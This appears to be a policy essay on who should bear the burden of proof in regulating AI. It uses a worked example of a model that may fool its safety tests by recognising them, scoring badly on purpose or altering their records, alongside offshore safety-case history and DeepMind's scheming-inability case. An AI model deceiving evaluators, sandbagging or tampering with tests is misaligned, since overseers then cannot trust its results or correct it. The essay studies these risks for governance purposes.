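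To compare these positions, suppose a committee is considering a requirement that developers provide evidence, before release, that a model will not undermine its own safety tests. A model could do this by recognising a test and behaving better than usual, deliberately scoring badly on a test for dangerous skills, or altering the test's records. A developer runs 3,000 tests on its new model and finds nothing wrong. A researcher on the committee replies that a model good at fooling tests would produce the same result.

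If the tests were independent and typical of real use, 3,000 tests without bad behaviour would put its rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of tests.) A model that carries out a million tasks a day could still misbehave up to a thousand times daily. The tests are typical of real use only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which is the point in dispute.

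### The case for putting the burden on developers

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators name the dangers and set a limit on the probability of each, and that developers present evidence that they stay below it. Its illustrative limits include one in 100,000 for widespread loss of control and one in 1,000 for an economic shock. The paper gives no period for these limits, which matters because risk adds up across models. If companies released 50 models a year and each carried a one in 100,000 risk, the total risk would be about one in 2,000 a year.

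One argument for this arrangement is that developers know more about their models than anyone else, and know it sooner. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that it is therefore more efficient to make developers work out how to keep a model safe. Governments have set up AI institutes with their own experts, but some of what a company's staff know would be hard to pass on even if the law required it. Sceptics can object that developers can also choose what to reveal. Giving developers the burden of persuasion as well would reduce this problem, because a company gains less by leaving gaps in the evidence if it loses when there are gaps.

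Developers also profit from a release, while much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. British safety law makes whoever creates a risk responsible for controlling it (Wilkinson, *Safety Cases*, 2002). But users benefit too, and a company eager to release a model is a poor judge of it. The usual solution is for the developer to write the safety argument and someone independent to judge it.

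Developers can probably also test their models with the least effort. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes a review of one argument published by Google DeepMind, which took six people about four person-months in total. The reviewers spent part of that time working out how the model might cause harm and what system surrounded it, which the company could have described more easily.

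Some of the feared harms are irreversible, so evidence that arrives after release may be useless. This is a reason to require evidence before release, but it doesn't establish who must produce it, since a government laboratory could also test the models. The argument for putting the burden on the developer also depends on the points about information and cost.

Finally, regulators in other dangerous industries already require developers to prove safety. Designers of American nuclear reactors, for example, must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. How strongly this supports the same requirement for AI depends on why it worked in those industries.

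### Safety cases for reactors and oil platforms

Under Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, every nuclear plant needs a licence, and one of the standard conditions is an adequate safety case. The offshore oil industry came to the idea much later, after a disaster on 6 July 1988 destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation.

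Regulations that followed in 1992 made it unlawful to operate an installation in British waters after November 1995 unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its safety case. Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, reports that operators finished the change that month. An accepted case also binds the company that wrote it, which, according to Wilkinson, commits an offence if it departs from it.

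HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how its specialists challenged safety cases by sending the company an "issue note" for each concern. A level 1 note meant that HSE would not accept the case until the company had resolved the problem, and a level 2 note meant that it might not. By March 1995 HSE had sent 13 notes at level 1 and 575 at level 2, and companies had resolved 545 of the 588. In a small sample, about one note in ten led to a tangible improvement in safety, and the rest led to a clearer explanation or more information.

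HSE had accepted 89 safety cases by then. The owner of one drilling rig failed to show that the risks to its crew were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew its case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

HSE also compared risks before and after the planned safety work on 13 installations. Expected deaths fell by about 70%, from four a year to 1.19, with most of the drop on three old platforms. HSE warned that other laws, and the industry's own response to Piper Alpha, had probably contributed. The figures are also predictions, taken from safety cases that the companies wrote themselves. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most people who use them think they do.

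### How a developer builds a safety case, and how others attack it

A safety case for an AI model has four parts. The scope specifies the model, who will use it and with what safeguards. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as less than a one in 10 million chance a year of an event that kills 1,000 people. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports each claim. Reviewers start by assuming the model is unsafe, so a missing step counts against the developer.

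Buhl and colleagues write that a developer can argue that its model is not capable of serious harm, that outside controls would prevent such harm, or that the model would not cause it even if it could. The developer can also rely on other AI systems that have checked the model. In 2024, only the argument from inability had reasonably established methods.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Scheming means secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm inside the company only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human saboteur and situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these.

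Reviewers challenge a safety case by looking for "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail. Barrett and colleagues found defeaters in both halves of this argument. They doubted that severe harm requires stealth, because a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without any stealth. Their other example, a bad software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of their own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how a hostile model would have to behave. But the CrowdStrike update does show that ordinary human oversight can let through a single change with enormous consequences.

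They also found that the test results gave only weak support to the claim that the model would lack these abilities in real use, because the tasks were narrow and DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had relied on the document when it released the model, so some of these gaps may be normal for a research paper.

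The argument covered use inside Google, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that a customer who buys the model does not get Google's oversight with it. The paper's authors know of no safety case arguing that a model is safe wherever it is used because it has the right aims.

### Does the burden amount to a ban?

Critics of placing the burden of proof on developers can object that nobody can prove a model safe, so requiring proof amounts to a ban. Alan Turing's work on the limits of computation gives this objection some support, because it implies that no general procedure can decide whether any given program is safe.

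*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains why this does not settle the matter. In logic, one counterexample can refute a $\Pi_1$ statement, and one example can establish a $\Sigma_1$ statement. A single failure shows that a system is unsafe, but no number of passed tests shows that it is safe. A single proof would show that, and engineers can design a particular system so that its safety has a proof.

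Such a proof guarantees safety only under four conditions. The proof checker must be sound, the underlying theory must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by it, and the mathematical description must match the system in use. The last two are very hard to meet for a chatbot. A proof that a chatbot won't help anyone build a weapon, for instance, would need a mathematical definition of which answers would help.

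The objection also overstates what a safety case requires. A developer must make a good argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use, and a developer with a fairly weak model can do that. HSE's system was also nothing like a ban, since HSE accepted 89 safety cases in under two years. But HSE let existing platforms keep working for two and a half years while it introduced the system, and an equally long allowance would outlast most AI models.

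For models with dangerous abilities, the critics are largely right that requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban of unknown length, and supporters should defend it as one. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such models reliably, and that developers should not release them until somebody could. A regulator would also refuse to license a reactor if its designers could not explain why it wouldn't melt down. But engineers knew a good deal about fires and explosions before Parliament required safety cases for oil platforms, whereas AI developers might have to wait for discoveries whose timing nobody can predict.

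### Large firms and careless rivals

Compliance with the offshore rules cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Managers at both large and small companies complained of bureaucracy, but it was a particular problem for small ones. One company had to write separate safety cases for installations of identical design. A similar duty on AI developers could protect the largest firms by making it expensive to compete with them.

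Buhl and colleagues reply that only a handful of well-funded companies build the most capable models, and that these companies can afford the cost. This is true of the present leaders, but the argument is weaker for a small company trying to catch up, which would start paying the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Templates and shared guidance would reduce the cost somewhat.

But small firms could also benefit if the duty moved work from them to their large suppliers. Many build products on models they buy, and must now design their own controls and show that these work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a trial in which this proved difficult, and recommends that developers supply a safety justification with each model, as component makers do in other safety-critical industries.

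Competitors who skip safety work are a harder problem. If a careful developer waits three months for a review and a careless one abroad does not, the careless one may win customers or take the technical lead. Britain applied its offshore rules to every rig in its waters, including foreign-owned ones, and a government can apply a rule to every model on sale in its territory. It can do much less about a model that a company uses privately in another country or puts online for anyone to download. This is a good reason for short reviews and agreements between countries, but a weaker reason for having no rule, because careful developers could then drop their precautions too.

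If the developer bears the burden of proof in the worked example, its 3,000 clean tests are not enough. It has to show that the tests would have caught a model that was trying to fool them. The clean record cannot show that, because such a model would wait until after testing to misbehave.

### The case for evidence of harm first

Others cite the same lack of evidence to argue that the burden should fall on those who want rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) disagrees with this view but collects several examples of it. Members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 partly because there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that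 of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a "high evidentiary standard" in a 2024 article, but only for "highly committal" policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the most detailed argument for this side. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that relies on a prediction must therefore be able to explain it.

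A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But AI has never driven a species to extinction, and critics of such forecasts find the suggested comparisons, such as the industrial revolution, uninformative about whether people could lose control of a machine. Forecasters could instead use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid from physics and the record of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

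That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", who have training in forecasting methods. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that repeating the tournament might produce different numbers.

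A good track record would not show whom to believe. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another is just as good but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet one common scoring method would need about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better.

This is a convincing argument against writing 3% into a law as if somebody had measured it, but it is less convincing about who should have to prove what. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the danger, for instance that people who already fear AI are more likely to join the field. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, partly because they find those reasons less persuasive but mainly because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden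 of proof. But the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced, and nobody can tell whether it is without considering the reasons on both sides.

They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this elsewhere. In a comment on the essay, one reader asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk needs other grounds for being confident about what would increase it.

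The argument does not rule out the clause about safety tests, because Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible. A bank that buys a model to check loan applications has good reason to care whether it behaves as it did in testing, whatever the bank thinks about existential risk.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues object that the existing evidence about AI is biased. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Legal advisers warn companies against writing dangers down because the documents may help an opponent in court. Researchers also tend to find what is easy to measure, such as a model's openly prejudiced remarks, rather than subtler associations that take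 much more work to detect.

Unprecedented harms leave no evidence until they happen. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. The example doesn't quite fit, because there was evidence of danger before the accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Wasil and colleagues quote, pointed out that hot gas had already eroded parts of the rocket in ways its designers did not expect. Engineers had seen this erosion but were reassured by the safe landings. The case is therefore better evidence that people misread a record of success than that such a record can contain no sign of danger.

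They also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy to the tobacco industry's long campaign for more research. The comparison shows how companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that a particular demand is unreasonable. They also complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies. Readers deserved to know about those ties, and several of the five have since listed company roles in print, but the article's argument still has to be judged on its merits.

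Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts on the packet is process. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

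Developers may answer that the paperwork would be a burden and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do much of this work. If stricter rules followed, it would be because policymakers found the reports persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

The two sides are fairly close on such rules. Many people who ask for strong evidence also want governments to encourage testing before release, monitor what models do afterwards, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Some also suggest agreeing in advance which findings would trigger which rules. This would let people who disagree about whether the evidence will appear agree on what to do if it does.

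Process rules are not always easy to tell from substantive ones. A duty to publish safety test results is a process rule, but it becomes substantive if the developer must also wait for someone to approve them. The clause in the worked example could be written either way. If its proposer has to show harm first, the proposer can cite experiments in which other models behaved differently under test, but cannot point to any harm and must account for 3,000 clean results. The committee might require the developer to publish those results, but it would not block the model's release.

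### The case for dividing the burden

Developers complain that they cannot prove a negative, and critics that they cannot prove a harm before it happens. Dividing the burden, much as Arcuri proposes, would require neither proof. The critic would need only to give some reason to think a specific route to severe harm is plausible, and the developer would need to answer only that point.

Dividing the burden assumes that outsiders can find plausible routes without seeing inside the company. Barrett and colleagues had only limited contact with DeepMind and worked largely from published documents, yet they raised concerns that any decision-maker would want answered. They would have had much less to object to if DeepMind had kept its safety case private. The division therefore works only if developers must first publish their basic argument.

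It also assumes that answering specific objections takes less work than making a general case for safety. This is plausible for a handful of objections, but a rival or a campaign group could file hundreds. HSE's issue notes caused less trouble because its own specialists wrote them, and normally discussed a concern with the company before sending one. Someone would have to screen critics' objections in a similar way, discarding repeats and any that don't include a mechanism. Whoever did this would have a good deal of power, because rejecting everything short of a demonstrated harm would in practice return the burden to the critics.

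Another worry is that a danger nobody has described would trigger no duty. But a developer with the full burden of proof can't address a danger it hasn't imagined either, so both arrangements would need monitoring after release.

### When the tests find nothing

Suppose the committee adopts the clause with a divided burden. The researcher objects that the developer's tests use invented companies and files, and that models can sometimes recognise such settings, as Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024. The objection names a mechanism and cites some evidence, so it meets the burden of production. The developer answers with its 3,000 clean results.

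Barrett and colleagues judged such evidence by whether it would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an honest model would get a clean record 95% of the time, and a model that fools its tests would get one 90% of the time. If the committee initially put the chance that this model was fooling its tests at 10%, the clean record would lower it only to 9.5%, so the developer's evidence, though extensive, hardly bears on the objection.

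It would be better to test the developer's tools for detecting deception. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving the tools a set of models, some of them trained to deceive, and seeing whether they can identify the deceptive ones even when all the models behave identically. Suppose the tools catch 80% of the deceptive models and wrongly flag 5% of the honest ones, and a committee thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer's real model is deceptive. If the tools find nothing in that model, the committee's estimate should fall to about 2.3%.

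The researcher might reply that a model would be harder to catch if it learned to deceive by itself than if somebody trained it to. The two sides could argue about this for months, so the committee has to decide who loses if the question remains open. If the feared harm is severe, the developer should probably lose, but only on the point the critic has raised.

| State of the evidence | Developer bears the burden | Rule proposer bears the burden | Divided burden |
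|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find nothing, and nobody has raised a specific doubt about them | Model waits | Model ships | Model ships |
| Tests find nothing, but a critic has shown a plausible way to fool them | Model waits | Model ships | Model waits |
| Tests find nothing, and the developer has shown that they catch most planted deceivers | Model ships if the remaining risk is below the regulator's limit | Model ships | Model ships, unless a critic raises a new doubt |

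For this clause, dividing the burden would often have the same result as placing it on the developer. Researchers already know that models can recognise tests, so someone would raise the point against almost every new model. The two arrangements would differ more for dangers that fewer people look for.

The developer's answer would hold only for the set-up it had tested. If a customer gave the model new tools or long-term memory, someone would have to check again. Critics would also need a deadline, because a developer that replaces its models every six months could not wait for many rounds of review. Barrett and colleagues took three months to complete one round, working about one day a week.
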